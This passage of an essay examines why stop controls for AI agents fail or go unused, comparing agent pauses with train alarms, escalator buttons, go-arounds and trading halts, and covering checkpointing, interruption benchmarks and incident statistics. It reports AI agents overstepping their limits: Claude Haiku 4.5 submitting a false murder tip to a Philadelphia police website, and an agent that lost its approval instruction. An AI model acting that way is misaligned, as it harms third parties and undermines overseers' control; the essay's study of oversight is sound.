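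Passengers pulled six more alarms after the train had stopped. About 100 seconds after the halt, the first passenger climbed out between two carriages. Around 13 people, including children, had left the train by the time the driver opened the doors, just under four minutes after it stopped. There was no fire, and nobody reported an injury. The halt also held up another train in the tunnel behind and suspended the westbound service for 19 minutes.

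The investigators attributed the passengers' fear more to the locked doors and the lack of any visible response than to the smoke. The passengers had used the stop correctly, but most of them had no sign that anyone had received the alarm. Smoke alone doesn't explain the fear, because a train at South Kensington produced heavier smoke in November 2013, judging by photographs, and passengers there reportedly stayed calm.

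London Underground responded to the recommendation about the alarm's design with a review and training but did not change the hardware, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB)'s *Recommendation(s) Status*. In May 2023 smoke entered another departing train, at Clapham Common, and an alarm stopped it with two carriages in the tunnel and four at the platform. About 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got out by themselves, according to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). RAIB listed a failure to apply and retain the lessons of Holland Park as a possible underlying factor.

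A stop control for an agent can fail its users in the same way. If it doesn't immediately confirm that it received the order and show what is still running, people will repeat the order or try something more drastic.

### What a halted agent leaves behind

A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. Suppose a company's purchasing agent is buying 40 laptops. It has to pay the supplier, book the delivery and enter the purchase in the accounts. It has also started a second agent to arrange collection of the old machines and scheduled a check on the delivery for every morning. Someone pauses it just after it sends the payment request.

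If an AI system is paused while waiting for a bank to confirm a payment, the pause does not cancel the payment. The system may have no record of whether the payment succeeded, and if it repeats the unfinished step when it resumes, the company using it may pay twice. Programmers guard against this by attaching a unique identifier to each request. If the system resends a request with the same identifier, the bank returns the original result without moving more money. This works only if the bank's system supports it and the AI system saved the identifier before the pause.

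A pause can also interrupt a group of steps that belong together. A program can group several changes within a single database so that either all of them take effect or none do. But the laptop order involves a bank, a supplier and an accounting system, and none of them can undo the whole order. Somebody has to finish the remaining steps or reverse the earlier ones with a cancellation and a refund. Until then, the company has paid for laptops with no delivery date, and its accounts don't show the purchase.

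The second agent may keep arranging to collect the old machines, leaving staff without computers. A stop control therefore needs a list of everything the run has started, including the background commands that OpenClaw's stop control can miss.

The morning check is easier to miss because nothing is running when the user looks. A timer stored on the server will start the agent again the next day, perhaps with the original instructions and no record that anyone paused it. If the user paused the agent because it was buying from a fraudulent supplier, the new run may follow up on the delivery or order again.

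#### Saving the work and starting again

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state from which it can resume. If a sudden halt loses everything since the last checkpoint, frequent saving makes each halt cheaper but takes time of its own. Let each save take *w* minutes, let *c* be the minutes between saves, and let halts come every *m* minutes on average. Saving takes up about *w*/*c* of the agent's time. A halt at a random moment loses *c*/2 minutes of work on average, or *c*/(2*m*) of the agent's time. The total is smallest when

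*c* = √(2*wm*)

If each save takes three seconds and the agent halts every ten hours, the best interval between saves is about 7.7 minutes, and a typical halt loses just under four minutes of work. If people halt the agent every hour, the best interval falls to about 2.4 minutes and the typical loss to 1.2 minutes. An agent that people pause often should therefore save more often, so that each pause loses less work.

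The formula covers only work that a checkpoint can restore. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's record does not unsend an email. If the copy dates from before the email, the agent has no record of sending it and may send it again. A checkpoint can also preserve the fault. If the record had already lost an instruction to wait for approval, as Yue believed her agent's had, the resumed agent will lack it too.

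The length of the pause also matters. Little will have changed after ten minutes, but after a weekend the laptops may have sold out and the agent's login may have expired. Both the agent and the person who lets it resume should check for such changes before the agent acts. The 737 MAX grounding had no end date, and each aircraft could fly again only after its operator had completed a list of corrections.

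OpenClaw now resumes some tasks automatically after a restart, which conflicts with all this. After a deliberate halt, it would be better to follow ISO 13850's rule for resets, under which releasing the stop should permit a restart but not cause one. To do that, the program has to record whether a person or a fault ended the run.

#### Choosing how hard to stop

The machine categories carry over fairly well to agents.

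| Category | Machine | Agent | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Kill the program and withdraw its credentials | Half-finished steps stay half-finished |
| 1 | Controlled stop, then power goes off | Refuse new tasks, finish or reverse the current step within a time limit, then withdraw credentials | Harm continues during the wind-down |
| 2 | Controlled stop, power stays on | Hold the run with its memory and access intact | The agent can act again at any moment |

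An ordinary pause looks most like category 2, since it keeps the agent's state. But unlike a robot arm, which needs power to hold its load, a paused agent can keep its state without access to the bank. A designer can therefore withdraw its credentials during the pause, which makes the agent much safer to leave overnight.

The choice between an immediate cut and a wind-down depends on how sure the person is that the run is harmful. If a harmful run does $1,000 of damage a minute, a 30-second wind-down adds up to $500 of damage. If the wind-down also saves $100 of cleanup, it is the better choice when the chance of harm is below 20%, and the immediate cut is better above that. Someone with only a vague suspicion should therefore use the wind-down, but someone who sees mail disappearing should cut the agent off immediately. The break-even point rises if the program blocks the most dangerous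 tools during the wind-down. The program, not the model, must carry out the wind-down, because a misbehaving model might misuse the extra 30 seconds.

Users can seldom find out beforehand which kind of stop a product offers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a review of thirty deployed agents by Leon Staufer and colleagues, found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries, according to Perez. Developers of 25 of the agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and most developers disclosed almost nothing about oversight or stop features. Some of those products may have good but undocumented stop controls, but a user who doesn't know whether "stop" also halts the helpers and timers has to find out during the emergency.

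### Tests of interrupted models

Researchers have begun to measure how well models handle interruptions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark built from 165 web tasks on five kinds of site, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a map. Each task normally allows up to 30 calls to the model. The researchers split each original request into an incomplete or mistaken opening request and a later message that adds a requirement, corrects an error or withdraws a detail.

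For each task, the researchers let the agent work from the opening request alone and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message (by default, 60% of the way through), and let the agent continue. The results below are for messages that added a requirement.

| Model | Tasks completed without the message, of 165 | Tasks completed with it | Change in output tokens per task |
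|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | +138 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | +671 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | +1,699 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 | +186 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 | +38 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 14 | 36 | +89 |

Haiku's output rose by 44% and Opus's by 8%, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, which roughly track the cost of running it. The number of actions hardly changed for any model. Most of the successes came within about ten actions of the message. Each model also failed between one and five tasks with the message that it had completed without it.

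All six models date from 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence about the best agents now. The uninterrupted agent never learns the full request, so the gap between the columns measures how much the message helped. Measuring how much the interruption itself hurt performance would require a third run, with the full request given at the start.

Interrupting a model while it is still reasoning can do more damage. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They focused on three small open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2, and used mathematics and programming problems. After recording the full reasoning on each problem, they cut it off at points from 10% to 90% of its length. They then demanded an answer, told the model to hurry, or changed the problem.

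When forced to answer at once, the models generally did better the later they were interrupted, so partial reasoning had some value. But after an early interruption they often went on reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. Wu and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage". An instruction to hurry sometimes made models drop their reasoning and give a wrong answer immediately. When that instruction came 30% of the way through, this accounted for over 90% of the new errors.

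Changes to the task caused the largest losses, with accuracy falling by up to 60% when the new information came late. When the update came at the 30% point, about 80% of the errors occurred because the model failed to check it and take it in. Adding a short prompt removed the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics questions and reduced it on the harder mathematics and the programming. If a user corrects an agent mid-run without halting it, the agent may therefore receive the correction but not use it.

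Neither study tests a pause. In InterruptBench the agent keeps running and receives more information, and Wu and colleagues give the model single problems and no tools. The results therefore don't show whether a stop order takes effect, what happens to a payment that is still being processed, or whether an agent can resume safely after a day. A useful test would halt agents at random points during tasks with real side effects, then count the steps they duplicated or abandoned after they resume.

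### Halts that cannot single out their target

The scope of a halt can add more to the disruption it causes than anything in the agent's state, as happened when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The US order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so everybody lost access.

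If such an order covers one user in five and all users do equally valuable work, a control that can only halt everyone interrupts five times as much work as the order requires. If the extra interruption prevents no further harm, the chance of harm needed to justify the halt also rises fivefold, from 4% to 20% in the running example. Any agent that relied on Fable 5 that evening would have lost its model mid-task.

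The wider halt may also have averted some harm. The government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that an American could use as easily as anyone else. Anthropic disputed the danger, objecting in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow bypass. It later reported that weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the multiplication holds whichever side was right about the risk.

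The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had a much narrower control, a smaller AI system called a classifier that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, so a user who triggers it loses only that one answer from Fable 5. The classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than before, so some of the disruption now falls on people whose work only looks suspicious.

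Regulators of physical machines also have to choose how much a pause should cover. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court objected to a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" that treated every rig as being as dangerous as the one that had failed, but the government replaced the order with another to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, according to Perez. By contrast, the December 2023 recall of about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road.

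## Why people leave a stop button unpressed

In February 2026, at a station near Boston, about a dozen people walked past a man who needed somebody to press an escalator's emergency stop button, and none of them pressed it. Few pauses are easier, since pressing the button takes one finger and no password, and stopping a nearly empty escalator interrupts almost nothing.

### Two accidents at Davis station

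Steven McCluskey, 40, fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, shortly before five in the morning on February 27. His clothing caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video in which riders pass him on the adjacent staircase for more than twenty minutes, with a marked stop button beside them. Two pulled at him briefly before moving on. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), about 12 people went by before someone called 911, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

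The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, then began a campaign reminding riders to use the stop buttons. On July 31 the same escalator caught a second rider. She fell backward after stepping on, and her clothing got stuck as she reached the bottom. The person ahead of her pressed the stop button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). According to Perez, the escalator stopped within about two minutes. Axios (2026) reported that the rider went to hospital, and Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reported that she had injured her hand.

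The February accident alone shows that a marked button within reach can go unused while someone is dying, but comparing it with the July accident can't establish that the campaign made the difference. As a rough test, suppose that the 12 people who passed McCluskey and the one who pressed the button in July were all equally likely to act. If exactly one of the 13 acted, the chance that it would be the person in July is 1 in 13, or about 8%.

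The 13 people faced different situations. The one in July was riding the same escalator, and the fall happened right behind them. The people who passed McCluskey before dawn found him already down, and some may have thought he was drunk or asleep. Riders may also have learned about the button from news coverage of his death, with or without a campaign.

In 2021 an escalator at the MBTA's Back Bay station in Boston began running backwards and injured nine people. A passenger found a red emergency stop button and pressed it, according to CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned*. An injured rider quoted in NECN's *MBTA investigates Back Bay escalator malfunction that injured 9* thought the injuries would have been much worse if no one had pressed it. The danger was obvious, since people were screaming and falling over one another.

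### Seeing the danger and knowing the button

The riders who pulled at McCluskey and the person who called 911 had noticed that he was in trouble and decided to do something about it, so indifference and waiting for somebody else to act don't explain why they left the button alone. Most likely, they didn't know about the button or didn't think of it.

Transit authorities have sometimes kept stop buttons obscure on purpose. Washington's at first didn't publicise its escalator stop buttons, Perez notes, because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Keeping a button obscure reduces false stops, but it hinders rescuers more than pranksters because rescuers don't have time to look for the button.

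A control that people need once in several years has to be obvious to someone who has never used it. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to "preplan" by noting where the buttons are as they approach. This is sensible, but few commuters will do it. Summer Yue would have needed the same foresight to know that "stop" would halt her agent but "STOP OPENCLAW" would not.

Other stops go unused because nobody sees the problem in time. Inspectors visited a Washington station in June 2026, after riders had been hurt there in May. According to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), the station manager told them that such injuries were common but was unaware of the ones in May. The manager also worried that staff could watch the live camera feed only from inside the station booth. A manager who leaves the booth to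 help a passenger therefore cannot monitor the rest of the station.

People can also notice a warning and misread it. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, high-pressure alarms began to sound at 2:51 one morning in 2014. The operators blamed a long-standing problem with liquid collecting in the vent pipes, which they believed was mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and the release killed four workers.

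The operators' guess about the most likely cause may well have been reasonable, but they could still have been wrong to carry on. In the earlier break-even example, a pause was worthwhile even when a run was 95% likely to be fine. Someone who sees an agent deleting files faces the same problem, because the agent is usually just tidying up.

### Permission and blame

After McCluskey's death, the MBTA announced that "anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency" (The Nightly, *Escalator accident*). A rider might well have assumed that the button was for staff. Employees often have better reason to doubt that they are allowed to stop a machine. US federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of a chemical process to "qualified operators". Other workers have a narrower right, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). They may refuse work that they reasonably believe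 would cause death or serious injury, but refusing doesn't shut down the plant.

California went further after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Its refinery rules now require employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. Many industrial companies have a broader policy, called stop-work authority, that lets any worker halt a job that looks unsafe.

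Such policies determine whether a worker may stop the job, but the worker still has to stop it in front of a supervisor who wants it finished. The employee in the earlier calculation already had full permission and faced no friction, yet still waited until the chance of harm reached 24%, so permission alone would not lower that threshold.

Stopping a job also exposes a person to more blame than letting it run. The person who stops it does so at a definite moment, in front of witnesses, and may never be able to prove that it was necessary, while anyone who lets it run shares the responsibility with everyone else who could have stopped it. Railways have sometimes made this imbalance explicit. The alarm handle in London's 1933 rule book carried the words "PENALTY £5 for improper use" next to the instruction to pull it. A frightened passenger who isn't sure what counts as improper may hesitate.

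On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who spots a problem pulls the andon cord, which lights a sign and calls a team leader. That section of the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of the work station, and halts only if the worker and the leader haven't fixed the problem by then.

Pulling the cord brings a second opinion before it interrupts any work, so the worker doesn't have to be certain that the fault justifies a halt. The person who responds also comes to help with the car, and how they behave makes the next pull easier or harder. The number of pulls is hard to interpret without knowing how responders behave, because a line with very few pulls may have very few faults or workers who have learned not to pull.

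An AI agent would need a stricter version. A car moves slowly enough for the team leader to reach it in time, but an agent can send dozens of emails before a colleague reads the alert. The program should hold the agent's next action as soon as somebody raises a concern, and release it if the colleague finds nothing wrong. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of the agent's time, and the person who raised it doesn't have to defend a full shutdown.

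### Expecting someone else to act

Psychologists have long suspected that people in a group hold back because each expects another to step in. But Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020), whose study of security-camera footage Perez cites, found that at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten real public conflicts. On that evidence, the inaction at Davis station was unusual.

But at least one person in a group can be likely to act even when each member usually does nothing. If ten people are watching and each independently has about a 21% chance of acting, somebody will act 90% of the time. The same person watching alone would do nothing in roughly four cases out of five. The footage also shows public conflicts, which are loud and obvious, whereas an agent quietly overwriting records attracts no attention.

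When a company sends an agent's alerts to a shared channel, each person may be less likely to act than someone who is solely responsible. Suppose one named person would act on a serious alert 60% of the time. Five people sharing the job would match that if each had about a 17% chance of acting, so a group can do better than an individual even when most of its members hold back. If each had a 10% chance, somebody would act only 41% of the time. These figures assume that people decide independently, which favours the group, because colleagues who see each other doing nothing may conclude that nothing is wrong. A company can avoid having to guess whether a group would do better by making one person responsible and still letting the others press the button.

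### Pilots who carry on landing

Airline pilots have few of these excuses. In a go-around, a pilot abandons a landing, climbs away and tries again. Airlines require one when an approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high by a set point. Pilots know the manoeuvre and have the authority to perform it. Yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis, which Perez cites.

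Nearly all of the aircraft in the other 97% land safely, so a pause would seldom have averted harm. A go-around also uses fuel, delays the passengers and carries some risk. Some pilots may judge correctly that they can still land, and some of the limits may be too strict. Even so, the 3% figure shows that training, authority and an explicit rule together don't guarantee that people will use a stop.

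Experience may make this worse. Suppose 1 unstable approach in 1,000 would end in serious harm. A pilot who continues 50 of them has a 95% chance of never seeing one go wrong, and could easily conclude that the rule is overcautious. But 50 safe landings are very weak evidence about a risk that small.

Perez notes that the industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore. These warnings alert pilots who haven't noticed that their approach is unstable. They also turn continuing the approach into a deliberate choice, which may help pilots who have noticed but are putting off the decision.

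### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez has tried to measure unused stops across AI systems, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex each coded 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules fixed beforehand. Removing incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

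In 972 cases, or 80%, nobody stopped the system. The definition of a stop is strict and excludes anything done after the harm is complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but that doesn't count as a stop.

Of those 972 incidents, 340 involved a stop that was available but unused. Available stops included legal powers that an agency or a court could have invoked, as well as buttons. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had built the technology or held the necessary authority. Unused stops are the smaller group overall, but the balance changes with how independently the system acted, as can be calculated from Perez's published counts.

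| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Stop possible but missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that only produce output | 883 | 155 | 190 | 538 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 59 |
| Systems that act over several steps with little supervision | 120 | 38 | 47 | 35 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 632 |

Among incidents where nobody stopped the system, someone had a stop available in 57% of those involving the most independent systems and 26% of those involving tools that only produce output. Perez emphasises that stops become more common as systems become more autonomous, rising from 18% to 32% of incidents. This is probably because a stop was available more often. Where one was available, people used it in about 45% of incidents in both groups, so they seem to have been no readier to stop an autonomous system than a simple one.

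These figures are rough. The two models agreed on whether a stop was available, unused or missing in just 60% of incidents, when about 41% agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32. Kappa can look too severe when most cases fall into one category, but 60% agreement is still low. The models agreed even less reliably on how autonomous a system was than on what stopped it. Perez also re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

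People used an available stop in 241 of 581 recorded incidents, or 41%, and left it unused in the other 340. That 340 is probably too high, because the rules for borderline cases mostly favoured "unused" over "missing". A larger bias is that the database under-represents successful stops, since there may be nothing to report if someone stops a system before it does any harm. If the database missed one successful stop for every one it recorded, the true rate of use would be 59%.

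The most independent group also contains few agents like Yue's. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic, and two-thirds of that group's incidents involved physical harm, so the table is better evidence about people beside a vehicle than about people supervising an email agent.

### Experienced users of coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides more direct evidence about software agents. It covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each of its actions, but they can switch to full auto-approval. They can also interrupt the agent at any point during a turn, the stretch of work between one stop and the next.

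Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in about 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, people will often use a stop button that is easy to use once they know the system well, which is the opposite of what happened at Davis station.

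Part of the increase could come from actions being more likely to need stopping when no one has checked them beforehand, but that can't easily explain all of it. Suppose only the share of auto-approved sessions changed, from 20% to 40%, and all sessions have the same number of turns. For the overall interruption rate to rise from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others. That gap is possible but unlikely, so something else about the users or their work probably also changed.

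Experienced users may bring harder tasks than they once did, and Anthropic found that people interrupt more on complex tasks. Experienced users are also a select group. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before then.

Most interruptions have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and Anthropic's staff couldn't check the underlying conversations by hand because of its privacy rules.

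The largest gap is that nobody knows how many turns people should have interrupted. Suppose two users each interrupt 9 turns in 100, correctly every time. If the first user's agent went wrong in 10 turns and the second's in 30, the first user missed one problem and the second missed 21. An interruption rate that rises with experience could therefore mean that users are supervising better, or that they are catching a smaller share of a growing number of problems.

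The increase in auto-approval is just as ambiguous. Users may be right to trust an agent that works well. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But if 1 session in 1,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, a user with 750 sessions has a 47% chance of never having seen a harmful one. Like the pilot who has always landed safely, that user may be confident just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

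Longer turns are harder to watch closely. Half of all turns last about 45 seconds or less, which a user can reasonably sit through. The longest 1 in 1,000 grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case they need to press a key, yet an undetected mistake has the most time to spread during these long turns.

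### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller Anthropic model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked the tip as spam. That October, Anthropic disclosed it among several unintended actions on real websites, all from its own evaluations and internal use. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune and The Business Times covered the case.

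Anthropic controlled the agent and could have halted it, so the effort of pausing was not the obstacle. A login that added a minute to the stop would have lengthened the two-month delay (about 86,400 minutes) by about 0.001%, so removing it would have saved almost nothing. The break-even model applies only when somebody is watching and has to decide whether to press the button. When nobody is watching, the chance of a pause is zero, however easy the button is to press.

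Stopping the agent after it submitted the form would not have recalled the tip, but someone who noticed later that day could still have told the police to disregard it. Anthropic eventually suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a much broader halt than stopping one agent in July would have been.

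## False stops and what trading halts show about them

Clearer signs and less blame would lead more people to press a stop button, and some of the extra presses would be mistakes. A false stop is a pause when continuing would have done no harm. Some are accidents, such as an elbow hitting the button. Others are misjudgements, as when an observer sees an agent deleting duplicate files and thinks it is deleting the originals. A few people press the button as a prank or because they gain from the halt. A faulty or misleading sensor can also stop a system without anyone deciding to stop it.

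Every false stop wastes time. The halt may also hurt someone, and if false stops are common, the people who respond to stops may no longer take them seriously.

### False alarms on trains

Passengers of Greater Anglia, a rail company in the east of England, used the emergency alarm without good reason 219 times in 2018, according to the Gazette (2019), a local newspaper. The alarms delayed trains by about 4,100 minutes in total, or roughly 19 minutes per alarm. The newspaper called these alarms hoaxes, but the company's head of safety described people who had slept through their stop or wanted to get off. One passenger created a real danger by pulling the cord, forcing the doors open and climbing down onto the track.

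Delays were shorter in other counts. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that Greater Anglia recorded 89 activations between April and early September 2021, which caused 1,032 minutes of delay and nine cancellations. The company classed most of them as malicious, but 13% came from passengers who wanted help. The Guildford Dragon reported 176 incorrect activations on South Western Railway, which caused 1,825 minutes of delay. One came from a passenger who felt anxious, and another from a passenger who had left luggage on a platform.

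To judge whether the alarms are too easy to use, we would also need to know how many uses were justified and in how many emergencies nobody used one. If the alarms saved one life in 2018, most people would probably accept 68 hours of train delays.

Greater Anglia threatens offenders with a fine of up to £1,000. If a 19-minute delay holds up 300 passengers who each value their time at £10 an hour, it costs them £950, so the maximum fine is about right if every offender pays it. If only 1 offender in 20 pays, the fine would have to be £19,000 for offenders to pay £950 on average, and a passenger who has heard of a £19,000 fine may hesitate during a real fire. London's byelaws reduce that problem by punishing only people who activate an alarm "without reasonable cause", as Perez notes. A passenger who makes an honest and reasonable mistake should therefore owe nothing, but few passengers will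 have read the byelaws, so some may still hesitate.

Since October 2017, Greater Anglia has also advised passengers who feel unwell to wait for the next station, where they can get treatment, instead of pulling the alarm, and to call 999 if the emergency is life-threatening. This probably helps most sick passengers and reduces delays. But people with no medical training must now judge how serious an illness is, and those who underestimate it will wait for the next station when they should have called for help.

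### Halts that cause injuries

Washington's transit officials feared that escalator pranks would make people fall. That danger was real, though Perez doesn't say how many people fell. Al-Sharif reports in *The Two Modes of Failure of Escalator Braking Systems* that 2.5% of unplanned escalator stops can lead to falls. At that rate, 219 prank stops a year would make people fall on five or six occasions. Stops caused by faulty equipment can also make people fall. At Washington's Dupont station, riders stumbled and fell when a handrail problem triggered an emergency stop, though NBC Washington reported no injuries.

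The main cause of these falls is the peak deceleration, the hardest jolt during the stop. Al-Sharif concludes that a limit of 1 metre per second squared would prevent most of them. At that rate, an escalator moving at half a metre per second stops in half a second, after 12.5 centimetres, so a gentler stop adds very little danger for someone whose clothing is caught. One escalator that Al-Sharif describes took about two seconds to stop, and its brakes did nothing for the first 0.7 seconds, so a faster response could make up for gentler braking.

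Brakes can also be too gentle. Pressing the stop button disconnects the motor, and if the brakes can't hold a crowded escalator, the passengers' weight drives it down faster and faster. Pressing again does nothing, because the power is already off. The same brakes may later pass a test on an empty escalator, which friction alone will stop. Al-Sharif's solution is a drive that measures or controls the speed and stops the escalator equally smoothly whatever the load. The wind-down that lets an agent finish a payment needs a similar check, because a time limit that suits one task may leave too much running when the agent has fifty under way.

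Metro, Washington's transit system, eventually found a better way to deter misuse than keeping the buttons obscure. By 2013, according to Metro, signs explained the buttons and warned against misusing them, and pressing one set off an alarm. The alarm draws attention to whoever pressed the button, which discourages pranksters and brings help to trapped riders.

A hinged cover prevents accidental presses but not pranks. In the earlier example of an agent that does $1,000 of damage a minute, taking one second to lift a cover would add about $17 of damage to each true stop, or about $1,600 over 95 true stops. If a false stop costs $50, the cover would have to prevent 32 of them to make up for that damage, compared with 3,800 for the two-minute login. A cover that a frightened stranger can't work out how to open would add much more damage.

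The damage to people's attention is harder to estimate in dollars. The 95 true stops avert $950,000 of harm. If the staff who review paused runs become so used to false alarms that they restart half of the harmful ones without checking them properly, $475,000 of that harm happens anyway. That is almost twice the roughly $250,000 of work that the false stops interrupt, and delay statistics would not include it.

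### How exchanges and brokers halt trading

Stock markets have much better data on stops than railways or escalators, because exchanges record halts and trades to a fraction of a second. Most of these halts come from circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit. Nobody has to risk blame by pressing a button, but the halt also happens without anyone judging whether it makes sense.

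The Dow Jones index of US shares fell 22.6% on October 19, 1987, and the industry adopted market-wide circuit breakers the following year. According to IEX, a US stock exchange, they tripped only once before 2020, in October 1997. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, sets out the rules as they stood then. If the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below its previous close, all trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall causes another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m. If both happened by mistake, trading would therefore stop for half an hour of a six-and-a-half-hour day.

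The circuit breaker relies on the index, so a wrong figure could halt trading in more than 9,000 securities. The system reads the index every second and has several backup data feeds. The MWCB Working Group also recommended that a separate organisation calculate the index independently. Better measurement is an attractive way to reduce false stops because it need not delay justified ones.

A separate rule, called limit up–limit down, requires trades in each security to stay within a band around its recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the security's main exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes, while other securities continue to trade.

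A firm-level kill switch blocks one firm's orders, so it is the closest of these controls to a pause on a single agent. Since 2011, the US market access rule has required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes or duplicates.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, showed in 2012 what can happen without such a switch. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

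In late July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one server. That server still held a trading program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders happened to carry the signal that activated it. The old program was built to count completed trades and stop when a customer's order was filled, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the program. When the market opened on August 1, the server began sending orders with no working counter to stop it.

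Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short. It lost over $460 million getting out of these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the server ran.

Knight's staff had warnings both before and after the market opened at 9:30 that morning. Between 8:01 and the opening, an internal system sent 97 emails that named the old program, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and exceeding it didn't block any orders.

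Knight had no procedure for halting the server and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians therefore looked for the problem while trading continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run the old program too.

Disconnecting would have been worthwhile for Knight even on slight suspicion of a serious fault. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have saved about $409 million. Suppose disconnecting for the morning would have cost $10 million in lost business. Stopping would then have been worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault was above about 2.4%. The losses probably grew faster after the failed repair, so an early stop might have saved even more.

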